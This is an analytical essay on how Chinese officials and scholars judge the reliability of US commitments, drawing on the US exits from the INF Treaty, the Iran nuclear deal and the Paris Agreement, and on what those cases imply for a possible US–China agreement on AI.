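# How China judges the reliability of US commitments, and what that means for an AI agreement

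## The three agreements, their legal form, and who speaks for China

Since 2018 the United States has left several international agreements that earlier US governments negotiated and joined, three of which matter most here. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required Washington and Moscow to destroy a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, gave Iran sanctions relief in return for limits on its nuclear programme. The Paris Agreement, also of 2015, requires its parties to set national plans for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and to report on them. Donald Trump took the United States out of all three in his first term. Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement, and Trump left it again. The usual Chinese word for such withdrawals is *tuiqun* (退群), literally "leaving the group chat".

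US withdrawals from past agreements may affect what China would want from an agreement on artificial intelligence. Under a US–China AI agreement, such as a limit on training the most powerful systems, each side would give something up immediately and benefit only if the other kept its word for years. Much would therefore depend on the reliability of the commitment, meaning how likely a state is to keep doing what it promised, including after a change of government. If Chinese leaders rated American reliability low, they might ask for a binding agreement, with obligations under international law, instead of a joint statement. They might insist on reciprocity, so that either side may stop complying if the other does. Or they might hedge by arranging their affairs so that China loses less if the US withdraws. However, Chinese officials may already discount every great power's promises, in which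 case the US withdrawals taught them little and mostly give them grounds to criticize Washington.

Chinese officials do link the US withdrawals to one another. At a press briefing on 6 August 2019, four days after the INF Treaty ended, Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, called the US exit "another withdrawal from the international obligations" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong*, 2019). He also listed the Iran deal, the Paris Agreement and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which George W. Bush had abandoned. He included Paris even though Washington had not yet sent its notice of withdrawal. But the briefing was about missiles, and it would take separate evidence to show that the same view applies to AI.

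### Leaving is not cheating

Exit risk is the risk that a partner leaves an agreement openly, and often lawfully. In its first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, for example, the United States notified the United Nations on 4 November 2019 and left exactly one year later.

Cheating risk is the risk that a partner stays in an agreement but secretly breaks its rules. The United States accused Russia of this under the INF Treaty, over a new cruise missile, and Russia denied it. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the US withdrawal, he complained that Moscow had refused to return to "real and verifiable compliance" (The Moscow Times, 2019).

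Cheating and exit have different remedies. Verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping the rules, helps against cheating but does very little against exit. Perfect inspection of American AI laboratories could assure Beijing that Washington was complying in 2028, but it could not show what a new president would do in 2029. To protect itself against exit, a partner needs long notice, benefits that both sides receive at the same pace, or a fallback of its own.

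Making an agreement harder to leave reduces the risk of withdrawal, but it also gives a party that complies less protection if the other cheats. The United States, for example, says it left the INF Treaty because Russia cheated.

### Three legal forms, and how a president ends each one

US lawyers use "treaty" more narrowly than most people, who apply it to any binding agreement between states. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, sets out the categories in *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (May 2018). A treaty in this narrower sense is an agreement that the president ratifies after two thirds of the senators present have consented. An executive agreement also binds the country in international law, but the president joins it without that Senate vote. Most US international agreements are executive agreements. A political commitment is a promise between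 governments that does not bind them in international law, though breaking it can have political consequences.

**The INF Treaty** had the most solemn form of the three. It mainly required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987. The Senate consented by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586*. Five days later, Reagan exchanged the ratification papers in Moscow and brought the treaty into force, according to a letter in the Reagan Library (1988).

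Withdrawing from the INF Treaty required far less than ratifying it. Gray and Costlow, who urged Trump to withdraw in *Time to Withdraw from the INF Treaty* (2018), explained that the withdrawal clause required a party to claim that its "supreme national interests" were at stake and to give six months' notice. Trump announced the decision on 20 October 2018 and gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, without another Senate vote. The treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

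The US Constitution sets a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them. Through the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress ended treaties together, in various ways. During the twentieth, presidents increasingly acted alone, and that became the norm. The best-known legal challenge concerned an exit that benefited Beijing. To normalise relations with China, Jimmy Carter gave notice that the United States would end its 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. Nine senators, led by Barry Goldwater, and sixteen members of the House sued. A district court agreed with them that Carter needed the approval of Congress or the Senate. An appeals court reversed that ruling, relying heavily on the treaty's own termination clause. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case without settling the constitutional question, with four justices holding that it was a political matter that courts should not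 decide. When 32 members of the House later sued over Bush's exit from the ABM Treaty, a district court dismissed that case too.

Congress could make it harder for a president to end a treaty. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service knew of no law that tried to stop a president from doing so, but suggested that such a law might greatly weaken the president's legal case. In December 2023 Congress passed a law of this kind that covers only the NATO treaty.

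The Obama administration treated **the Paris Agreement** as an executive agreement and joined without asking the Senate. Lawyers broadly accept that a president who can enter such an agreement alone can also withdraw alone. But the agreement itself delays withdrawal. Under Article 28, a party can give notice only after the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and must then wait another year, so the withdrawal Trump announced in June 2017 did not take legal effect until November 2020. Biden signed the papers to rejoin on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, and the United States became a party again 30 days later, on 19 February.

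The second US exit from the Paris Agreement showed how little a notice period can constrain a government. Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025 declared that the United States would consider its obligations over as soon as it gave notice. The UN applied Article 28 and recorded an exit date of 27 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025). In the year between notice and exit, the United States was still formally a party to the agreement, though its government considered its obligations over.

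**The Iran deal** was a political commitment. Nobody signed it, and its text refers to "voluntary measures". The US committed to sanctions relief, which Obama provided partly by revoking executive orders and partly by waiving sanctions that Congress had written into law. The waivers lasted between 120 days and a year, depending on the statute, so the deal depended on presidents continuing to renew them. A president could leave the deal just by issuing new orders and letting the waivers expire.

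The UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal on 20 July 2015 in Resolution 2231 and attached the full text. Some observers argued that this turned parts of a voluntary plan into binding obligations. The Congressional Research Service did not resolve that question, but noted that US domestic law allowed the United States to reimpose the sanctions even if doing so broke international law.

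Side by side, the cases look like this. The INF dates agree with those the U.S. Department of Defense lists.

| | INF Treaty | Iran nuclear deal | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US legal form | Treaty with Senate consent, 93–5 | Political commitment, endorsed by the UN Security Council | Executive agreement |
| China's role | Not a party | Negotiator and participant | Party since 2016 |
| US joined | Signed 8 December 1987; in force 1 June 1988 | Concluded July 2015; sanctions relief from 16 January 2016 | 3 September 2016; again 19 February 2021 |
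| Stated US reason for leaving | Russian violations | Limits that expire; no curbs on missiles or on Iran's regional activities | 2017: unfair cost to the US economy. 2025: out of line with US values and economic aims |
| Notice required | Six months | None | One year, and only after three years in force |
| US left | 2 August 2019 | 8 May 2018 | 4 November 2020; again 27 January 2026 |

These cases give little reason to hope that a more formal legal status would keep a US president in an agreement. The treaty, which 93 senators had voted for, ended six months after the US gave notice. Leaving the executive agreement, which the Senate had never voted on, took a year from notice. The withdrawal clause set the notice period in each case, regardless of the agreement's category under US law.

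Still, the INF Treaty lasted 31 years and survived four changes of president before the fifth ended it, while the first new president after Obama abandoned both of Obama's agreements. Support in both parties, which an agreement needs to win two thirds of the Senate, is a more likely reason for the treaty's survival than the Senate vote itself, though three cases are too few to say more than that.

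Once Congress has written an agreement into US law, only Congress can repeal that law, even if a president leaves the agreement. If Congress turned the terms of an AI agreement into rules for American AI companies, those rules could survive a US exit. Congress could also write them to lapse automatically when the agreement ends, as it has done in several trade laws. Still, a Chinese negotiator worried about exit might reasonably care more about such a statute than about whether the agreement is called a treaty.

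### Who speaks for China

The evidence for Beijing's view of these agreements is in Chinese texts, which vary in authority. Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, in a study for the US series China Strategic Perspectives, ranked such texts by who stands behind them. Among leaders, the Communist Party's general secretary outranks a Politburo member, who outranks a minister. A statement in the name of the Chinese government outranks one from the foreign ministry, which outranks a spokesman's remark at a press briefing. In the press, only *People's Daily* speaks for the party's Central Committee, and only in certain formats, chiefly the formal editorial and the "commentator article". Godwin and Miller devised the ranking to detect threats of war, so it measures a statement's authority, not its sincerity. By this ranking, Fu Cong's 2019 briefing is official but has low authority.

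Leaders' speeches are the best evidence of settled policy, and small changes in them matter. Richard Bush, a Taiwan specialist, gives an example in *Where Brookings experts read about China*. Earlier Chinese leaders said that Taiwan could keep its armed forces after unification. Xi Jinping's speech of 2 January 2019 left that out, and Bush is sure the omission was deliberate. If a leader stopped mentioning a US promise, or began to attach a condition to it, that change would deserve the same attention.

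The government's information office publishes white papers that give the official case at length. Wang Chen, a former head of that office, called them a "comprehensive and precise introduction" to the government's stance, according to the South China Morning Post's *White papers*. But Chang Ching, writing about a Chinese white paper on military strategy, said it shows the image that Beijing wants to project and gives the armed forces no formal direction. A white paper is good evidence of what China argues in public but poor evidence of what its leaders tell one another. The authority of an article in a party journal such as *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's magazine, depends largely on who wrote it, so Xi's articles there count as a leader's statements but a professor's do not.

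State media commentary causes the most trouble because it is quick, quotable and often in English. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) criticized foreign journalists for treating the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid under *People's Daily*, as the voice of Beijing. Its editorials are not authoritative statements of the leadership's views. The standing of "Zhong Sheng", a *People's Daily* pen name that sounds like "voice of China", is less clear. Michael Swaine, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, first called these columns quasi-authoritative but later classified them as non-authoritative, though more prominent than other sources of that kind. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that such pieces do show the bounds of acceptable debate.

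Scholars' relation to policy is harder to determine. Feng and He (2019), in *Why do Chinese IR scholars matter?*, offer four models of the role that China's international relations scholars play: a community of experts with influence, sellers in a free market of ideas, signallers of policy, or mirrors of it. We can use an influential expert's article as a possible sign of what officials will think next year, but an article that mirrors policy only reflects what they have already decided. Mokry (2025), in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, finds that influence depends on an expert's closeness to the state and on how much advice the leadership wants at the time. The party has strengthened think tanks since 2015, but after 2016 university scholars faced tighter ideological control, more vetting of publications and a sharp rise in investigations and dismissals. A scholar's explanation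 of an American exit published in 2012 was therefore written under quite different conditions from one published in 2022, even if the wording is similar.

Remarks to foreigners call for extra caution. Propaganda officials have authority to coordinate with the experts who often speak to foreign media, according to testimony in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011). Yet Ryan Hass, a former US official who contributed to the same Brookings collection as Bush, gets his best insights from private exchanges with Chinese counterparts, which he treats with some scepticism. He also distrusts any Western study in which the Chinese sources all agree.

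### What propaganda hides

American exits are useful to Chinese propagandists, and there is good research on how they use them. Christopher Carothers, in a chapter of Myers, *Analyzing China's Domestic and Foreign Policies*, started with nearly 7,000 pieces from four international columns in *People's Daily* from 2004 to 2023 and read all 1,776 that mention the United States at least four times. He found three recurring stories: America is a dangerous hegemon, America has bad values, and America is in decline. All three became more common and harsher from about 2018. In 2019 and 2020, a piece with at least one of them appeared every 3.4 days on average. Carothers calls the pieces editorials, but most would rank well below that on Godwin and Miller's ladder, so the study is better evidence of the message than of policy. *America the Failure?* (Carothers and Freedman 2025) reports the same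 three stories from a slightly different set of 1,761 pieces.

Chinese commentators cite the US withdrawals mainly as proof that the United States is in decline and can no longer shape the world. *America's fickle commitments* (Yu, 2025), an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, lists the US exits from UNESCO, the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization and calls them "a telling sign of America's decline". That is a different claim from "Washington would break an AI agreement". Carothers argues that such criticism is also meant to make the party's own rule look better at home by comparison. A writer with that aim would cite the exits whether or not they had led China's leaders to change any plans.

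The timing of the criticism supports this. Carothers links a dip in 2017, the year Trump announced the first exit from Paris, to a short period when Beijing was trying to reset relations. A week before Trump's inauguration that January, censors reportedly told Chinese media to use only the official news agency's copy on US–China relations and banned unauthorised criticism of Trump, though The China Project cautions that such leaked orders are hard to authenticate. Criticism softened again around the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023. The pattern has exceptions. *China's Rage Machine*, by Miles Yu of the Hudson Institute (who is unconnected to the CGTN piece), describes harsh Chinese rhetoric only days before a Trump visit to Beijing. Even so, the volume of complaint is a bad gauge of distrust, because it can fall while the American record gets worse.

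The complaints can still be sincere. Carothers thinks the party means its own officials to believe these stories, which draw on real events, and people do come to believe what they repeat. *One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations* (Zhang and Zhou 2025) compared *People's Daily* with the question-and-answer site Zhihu from 2011 to 2022 and found that both turned against the United States but with different arguments, so the public is not simply reciting the official line. Public text can establish what Chinese officials say, to whom, and when they change it, but not how likely Xi thinks it is that the next American president will keep a promise. Conduct is better evidence of that, especially when it requires a sacrifice, such as refusing to make a concession without getting one in return or spending money so that China can manage without the United States.

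## The INF Treaty, a ratified treaty that China had not joined

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried conventional or nuclear warheads. Missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. The ban applied worldwide, partly because of Japan. According to Tosaki's *Nuclear arms control in a post-INF Treaty period*, the negotiators had considered removing the missiles from Europe and letting Moscow keep its SS-20s in Siberia and the Far East. Japan's prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, strongly urged Reagan to reconsider, and the two sides agreed to eliminate the missiles everywhere.

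China gained from the treaty without joining it. Moscow had to scrap missiles in Siberia that could have hit Chinese cities, and Washington could not put such missiles on land in Japan, South Korea or Guam. China faced no limits and built the world's largest arsenal of conventional missiles of this kind. *China's Approach to the INF Treaty and the Development of Intermediate-Range Missiles*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, reports that shortly before the treaty ended, China had about 1,200 ballistic missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres, aimed at Taiwan and at US bases in South Korea. China also had up to 250 DF-21s that could reach US bases in Japan, perhaps 300 cruise missiles, and 30 to 36 DF-26s that could reach Guam. As much as 95% of China's missile arsenal would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

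So when Trump left the treaty he broke no promise to China, but he did end an arrangement that had cost China nothing.

### Ten months of statements

On Saturday, 20 October 2018, Trump announced his decision to withdraw from the treaty. He said the United States would have to develop the banned weapons unless Russia and China both agreed to stop. That Monday, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying warned of "multiple negative effects" and said it was "completely wrong to use China as an excuse" (Bloomberg's *China Says U.S. Should 'Think Twice' About Leaving Missile Pact* (2018)). Xinhua, the official news agency, published a milder English version, in which Hua called it wrong to "link" the withdrawal to China (*China urges relevant countries to resolve INF Treaty disputes through dialogue, consultation* (2018)). A day later, when a reporter asked about Trump's wish to bring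 China into the treaty, Hua answered that China would not yield to any form of blackmail (TASS's *Chinese diplomat on looming INF exit*).

The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. China wanted the United States and Russia to keep the treaty but refused to join it. Another spokesman, Geng Shuang, said that day that China regretted the US decision and opposed any attempt to make the treaty multilateral. "It is an urgent task to uphold and implement the current treaty," he said, rather than to write a new one (CGTN's *China opposes U.S. withdrawal from INF treaty*).

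Two weeks later, at the Munich Security Conference, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, appealed to China to join a wider treaty. Yang Jiechi, then a member of the Politburo, turned her down. His rank gives his answer more authority than anything a spokesman said that year. He argued that China built only what its defence required and threatened nobody, and that a wider treaty would place unfair limits on the Chinese military, according to VOA's *China Rebuffs Germany's Call for US Missile Deal With Russia* (2019). Chinese military officials in Munich were a little more forthcoming and set a condition for talks, though one Washington was never likely to accept. They said discussion would be possible only after the United States had withdrawn its sea- and air-launched cruise missiles from Asia, as PISM reports.

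By the time the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, Chinese officials had moved from expressing regret to describing American motives. Hua said the real purpose of the withdrawal was to seek "unilateral military and strategic advantages", according to CGTN's *China opposes U.S. withdrawal from the INF nuclear treaty* (2019). Within three weeks the United States tested a ground-launched version of the navy's Tomahawk cruise missile off California, and Geng repeated Hua's accusation almost word for word (CGTN's *China* (2019)).

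### What Fu Cong argued

Fu Cong gave the fullest official account at his briefing on 6 August, between those two statements. He began by calling the exit an act of unilateralism and another abandoned obligation. He then discussed American plans for missiles in Asia and warned that China "will not stand idly by". Finally, he said China had "no interest" in three-way talks with Washington and Moscow on cutting nuclear arms.

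Fu brought up the Paris Agreement and the ABM Treaty only after a reporter had asked about Iran. He said the United States was shaking the foundations of the arms control regime, and in the same answer he returned to missiles "at China's doorsteps". US presidents openly withdrew from all four agreements, but the agreements are otherwise very different. The Paris Agreement has nothing to do with arms, and Washington accused its partner of secretly breaking the rules only in the INF case. Fu did not say that the United States had violated the INF Treaty by leaving it. That claim would have been hard to defend, because the United States had used the treaty's withdrawal clause.

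Fu declined to take sides on Russia's alleged cheating. He said that Washington and Moscow each accused the other, and that parties to a treaty often disagree about compliance. "The correct way to resolve this is through consultation and negotiation," he said, and leaving was the wrong way. He added that American officials were planning a missile test before the end of the month and were already discussing deployment, so people had the feeling that Washington was "well prepared" to leave. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, Fu called both the alleged Russian violation and China's absence from the treaty "pure pretexts" and said the United States wanted to be free to build missiles.

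Fu's weakest answers concerned China's own missiles. A reporter said that 80 to 90% of them fell within the banned range. Fu replied that the United States had little to worry about because such missiles could not reach the American homeland. This ignores US forces and allies in Asia, which the missiles are meant to threaten. He also called missiles on a country's own soil defensive and missiles stationed abroad offensive, and he reminded Americans of the Cuban missile crisis. By that distinction, US missiles on Guam would be defensive, since Guam is US territory. But when another reporter asked about Guam, Fu agreed that the United States had a right to defend it, then said that missiles there would be "very provocative" because the island is so close to China.

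Fu refused trilateral talks on the grounds that China's nuclear arsenal was far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. He said France and Britain took the same view of their own arsenals. He wanted the United States and Russia to keep their existing treaties and make further deep cuts, which would "create conditions" for others to join. When a reporter asked whether China would also refuse to join a successor to New START, the treaty that capped US and Russian long-range weapons, he said yes. He did not give American unreliability as a reason for staying out, although the United States had left the INF Treaty four days earlier. A government that mainly feared a US exit could easily have used that argument.

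### The American case

In a statement released by the White House on 1 February 2019, Trump accused Russia of having violated the treaty "with impunity" for far too long by covertly developing and fielding a prohibited missile. He offered to stop the withdrawal if Russia destroyed all of those missiles and their launchers within six months, and said that the NATO allies fully supported him. *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations* (Chin, 2019) reports that Western officials put the number of these missiles, 9M729 ground-launched cruise missiles, at nearly 100 deployed in four battalions, and that the United States gave their maximum range as 2,500 kilometres. Russia denied the violation and made a counter-charge that American launchers in Europe could fire Tomahawks.

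Fu's advice to consult is not much help in this case. Washington had made its accusation public in 2014, and in December 2018 it gave Moscow another 60 days to comply. A state that has failed for years to talk its partner out of what it believes is cheating can tolerate the violation, match it or leave. Fu did not say which he would recommend.

His claim that Russia was not the only reason for the exit is better supported. US commanders had complained since 2014 that the treaty restricted their plans in Asia, and Congress funded new missiles in the 2018 and 2019 defence budgets, before the exit took effect. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, described a widespread and long-standing concern in Washington that the treaty kept the United States from countering Chinese missiles (*Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty*, 2018). Trump himself had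 named China on the first day. But "pretext" implies that the Russian missile did not matter, which is inconsistent with the allied support and the long dispute. More likely, Russia's conduct gave Washington a legal and diplomatic case for an exit that many officials already wanted because of China.

### Broken promises or nearby missiles

Most of the Chinese complaint was about missiles. Only two of the eleven questions at Fu's briefing, on Iran and on Russian cheating, concerned whether states keep their agreements. Reporters chose those questions, so Fu's opening remarks are a better guide to China's concerns. In them, he threatened a response only to the deployment of US missiles in the region. He urged Japan, South Korea and Australia by name not to host the missiles, and said China would "wait and see" until they arrived.

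The fear had solid military reasons. As Zhao describes the thinking in 2018, Chinese strategists expected American missiles on nearby land to shift the military balance along China's coast, even if they carried conventional warheads. They also worried that the missiles could destroy much of China's small nuclear force before it could be used, a threat that would push Beijing into a large build-up. China would have had these worries even if Washington had never signed the INF Treaty.

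Zhao reports a view, common in Beijing at the time, that the great powers only pay lip service to arms control and that both Russia and the United States had long been secretly preparing a way out of the INF Treaty. Many Chinese strategists, he writes, regarded arms control as a game of power politics. This view implies a low opinion of Moscow's reliability as much as Washington's, and it seems to predate Trump's exit from the treaty. People who held it would have taken the events of 2019 as confirmation.

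The arguments against joining a multilateral treaty also concerned an unequal bargain. Shen Dingli, an international relations scholar in Shanghai whom Tosaki quotes, argued that Washington wanted to stop other countries from improving their missiles to keep its own regional hegemony. He asked whether a country "immune to arms control" would itself accept any kind of disarmament. Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on China's nuclear policy, thought the United States had not seriously tried to bring China into a treaty. If it had, he wrote, it would have been discussing what it might give up in exchange for one of China's most valuable military capabilities, and he saw no sign of that. Even if the United States had always kept its commitments, China would have had to destroy nearly all of its missiles while American ships and aircraft kept theirs.

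### The ABM Treaty as the earlier case

The ABM Treaty is the closest match among the other exits on Fu's list. The 1972 treaty strictly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, on the reasoning that neither side would dare to strike first without a shield against retaliation. The Senate consented by 88 votes to 2. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal without returning to the Senate, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Bush said that it prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states", and did not accuse Russia of cheating.

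China was not a party to the ABM Treaty either, but it again had a military interest in the treaty's survival. China had so few missiles that could reach the United States that a missile shield far too thin to stop a Russian attack might stop a Chinese one. PISM notes that Beijing connected the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty with earlier American efforts to link the missile defences of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It also dates the growth of China's nuclear arsenal from 2002, the year the ABM Treaty ended, but does not claim that the treaty's end caused the growth.

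The ABM exit supports Fu's argument more strongly than the INF exit does. The United States had no violation to complain of and left because it wanted a weapon that the treaty forbade. A conventional Republican president made that decision, so a Chinese official who remembers it has a reason not to attribute the later exits to Trump's personality.

### The missiles arrive, and New START ends

The deployments that Fu warned about have since begun. The US Army's Typhon launcher can fire Tomahawks from land, which the INF Treaty would have prohibited. The army first sent it to the Philippines, which angered Beijing (Chávez (2025), in *The Philippine Missile Crisis*). It went to Japan in September 2025, and China objected again (Chavez (2025), in *China bristles at US Army's Typhon missile launcher in Japan*). A Typhon returned to Japan for military exercises in the summer of 2026, this time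 near Kanoya Air Base on the southern island of Kyushu. With a range of up to 1,600 kilometres, it is the longest-range ground-based weapon ever deployed in the country, according to Xinhua's *Russia warns Japan over U.S. Typhon missile deployment* (2026).

On 21 September 2026 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called Typhon a "strategic offensive weapon" that threatened the strategic balance. He said China had protested repeatedly and sent Tokyo a diplomatic note. He directed his criticism at Japan, and described the launcher as further evidence of Japanese "remilitarization". Neither Xinhua's *China urges Japan to stop any attempt at "remilitarization"* (2026) nor the Global Times' *Japan's deployment of Typhon missile system another example of Japan's accelerated remilitarization* (2026) reports him mentioning the INF Treaty or the American decision to leave it. Tact may partly explain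 the omission, since Beijing was quarrelling with Tokyo while arranging meetings with Trump. Even so, seven years after the US withdrawal, China was objecting to the missiles as strongly as ever but had dropped its complaint about the treaty.

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. The Senate had approved it in 2010 by 71 votes to 26. It ran for ten years, and Biden extended it for the five more that its terms allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said that it would keep to the limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Vladimir Putin offered to go on respecting them while the two sides worked out a new arrangement, and Trump turned the offer down. The treaty ended without either side withdrawing or having to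 break its central limits, so a partner that wants lasting restraint has to consider when an agreement expires as well as whether the other side might withdraw.

Beijing reacted calmly to the expiry of New START. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called it regrettable and urged Washington to resume its dialogue with Moscow, according to TRT World's *China urges US–Russia talks after nuclear arms control treaty expires* (2026). He described the treaty as "of utmost importance" to strategic stability, but said in the same briefing that China would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" (Prothom Alo's *China rejected calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses*). Unlike Fu in 2019, Lin did not talk of countermeasures. The end of New START removed the last limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals, but it put no new launcher near the Chinese coast. China's milder reaction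 is therefore the best single piece of evidence that missiles were the larger part of its INF complaint. This evidence is not conclusive, because Lin had reason to be polite. Trump and Xi had spoken by telephone the day before the expiry and were planning a spring summit, as the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* notes.

Washington replied that China had become part of the problem. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said in Geneva on 6 February that a new agreement would have to address "the breakout growth" of China's nuclear stockpile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. US officials also accuse China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, with a yield equal to about ten tons of explosive. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*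 (2026) treats the charge as unconfirmed, but a confirmed test would violate the 1996 test ban treaty, which China has signed. Americans also have their own grievance about broken promises. In the early 1990s, Washington and Moscow made political pledges to cut shorter-range nuclear weapons. A Conference on Disarmament paper, available through the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), argues that the United States earnestly kept its pledges while Russia modernised and expanded those forces.

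### From refusal to a dialogue without limits

China has refused trilateral arms control talks under two American presidents. Trump's first administration ended in January 2021 without China agreeing to join, according to CISAC's *What comes after New START?*. China's wording has barely changed since Fu's briefing. Two days before New START expired, Lin called the demand "neither fair nor reasonable" (Zhang (2026), in *China calls arms control talks with US, Russia 'neither fair nor reasonable'*). On 16 October 2026, his colleague Mao Ning said it was also impossible (孟 (2026), in *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*).

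Five weeks later Xi hosted Putin and Trump in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They declared that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation. This takes up half of one point in the four-point text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration sets no limits or timetable and does not mention negotiations. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

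Xi's remarks may matter more than the declaration. He repeated that nuclear weapons should eventually be destroyed but, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out, omitted the usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. Omissions by a Chinese leader are often deliberate, but Xi was speaking as the host of a peace summit, only a month after Mao's "impossible", so it would be rash to treat this one as a new policy.

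That morning, however, Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 of his own. This is Trump's paraphrase, but it fits what Chinese officials have said in public since 2019. They have asked for cuts to the American arsenal, but not for a stronger legal guarantee that Washington would stay in whatever it signed.

China also declined to continue nuclear arms control talks with the United States after a meeting in November 2023, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan.

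### What Chinese analysts conclude about ratified treaties

Gao Fei, vice-president of China Foreign Affairs University, which trains many of the country's diplomats, drew the most direct lesson from the end of the INF Treaty. He wrote in a China Daily opinion piece that any agreement will be "meaningless" if the parties break international rules and leave it unilaterally "to serve their own narrow interests" (Gao (2019), in *Scrapping of treaty makes future of world uncertain*). He presented the American exit as the latest in a series of US withdrawals that began in January 2017. But he also wrote of "the exit of both signatories", since Putin had suspended Russia's participation in July 2019. He wanted every participant in future agreements to be a responsible stakeholder.

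Neither Gao nor Fu mentioned the Senate's consent to the INF Treaty, though an American lawyer might consider that consent the most important thing about it. Fu listed the treaty alongside a deal that nobody had signed. Some Chinese scholars, including Jiang He, have examined the US exit as a question of law. Chinese officials and strategists, however, seem to assume that a great power stays in a treaty for as long as the treaty suits it, however formally it joined. On that assumption, Senate consent gives little assurance that the United States will stay. China has still proposed binding treaties of its own, including a ban on weapons in space that it put forward jointly with Russia.

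## The Iran nuclear deal, a political commitment that China had joined

When the United States left the Iran deal in May 2018, it abandoned a commitment it had made to China as well as to Iran. China had negotiated the deal alongside the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, and sat with the other participants on the Joint Commission, which oversaw the deal. Chinese companies then lost contracts and customers because of the US exit. Of the three exits, this one is probably the most likely to have changed Beijing's opinion of American promises.

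### The bargain

Ma Xiaolin (2018) summarised the deal's main terms in *美国恢复制裁与伊核协议前途探析*. Iran had to cut its stock of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to under 300. It also had to give up many of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and rebuild its Arak reactor so that the reactor could not make plutonium for weapons. Once inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had taken these steps, the UN would end its sanctions, and the United States and Europe would ease theirs.

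Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, also set up a "snapback" procedure for restoring UN sanctions. A participant that thought Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments could notify the Council, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single Western permanent member could restore the sanctions, and China and Russia could not stop it. China voted for this arrangement in 2015, even though this meant giving up its veto over restoring the sanctions.

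American sanctions relief was even easier to end because it depended on waivers. One waiver was due for renewal by 12 May 2018 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018), and Trump announced the US exit four days before then.

### Three Chinese complaints

China's first official reaction was restrained. On 9 May 2018, foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang said that China regretted the decision and called on all parties to return to the deal and carry it out "in good faith" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2018). A few days later, Liu Bin, a senior Chinese diplomat, warned that the exit might undermine the whole system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (Interfax's *China sees U.S. pullout of Iran deal as threat*). Chinese critics later made three complaints, which have different implications for the reliability of US commitments.

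**The United States left the deal even though inspectors had found that Iran was complying.** Early that May, after Israel's prime minister accused Iran of lying about its past weapons work, China's foreign ministry pointed out that the IAEA had verified Iranian compliance at least ten times, as Emma Scott reported on the website LobeLog. The US State Department had repeatedly reached the same conclusion, according to *Can America's Credibility Survive the Death of the Iran Nuclear Deal?* (Preble, 2018). Six months after the exit, the IAEA's director general told the UN that Iran was still within the limits. This complaint is stronger than anything Chinese officials said about the INF Treaty, where Washington could cite a serious charge of cheating.

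**The United States penalised companies from countries that stayed in the deal.** The renewed sanctions included secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreign firms that deal with Iran. Geng objected to them on the first day as "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of American law against companies outside the United States. Ma, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, compared them to *lianzuo*, the old Chinese practice of punishing a criminal's relatives and neighbours. A state that leaves an agreement normally stops providing its own share of the benefits, but the United States also stopped other countries from providing theirs.

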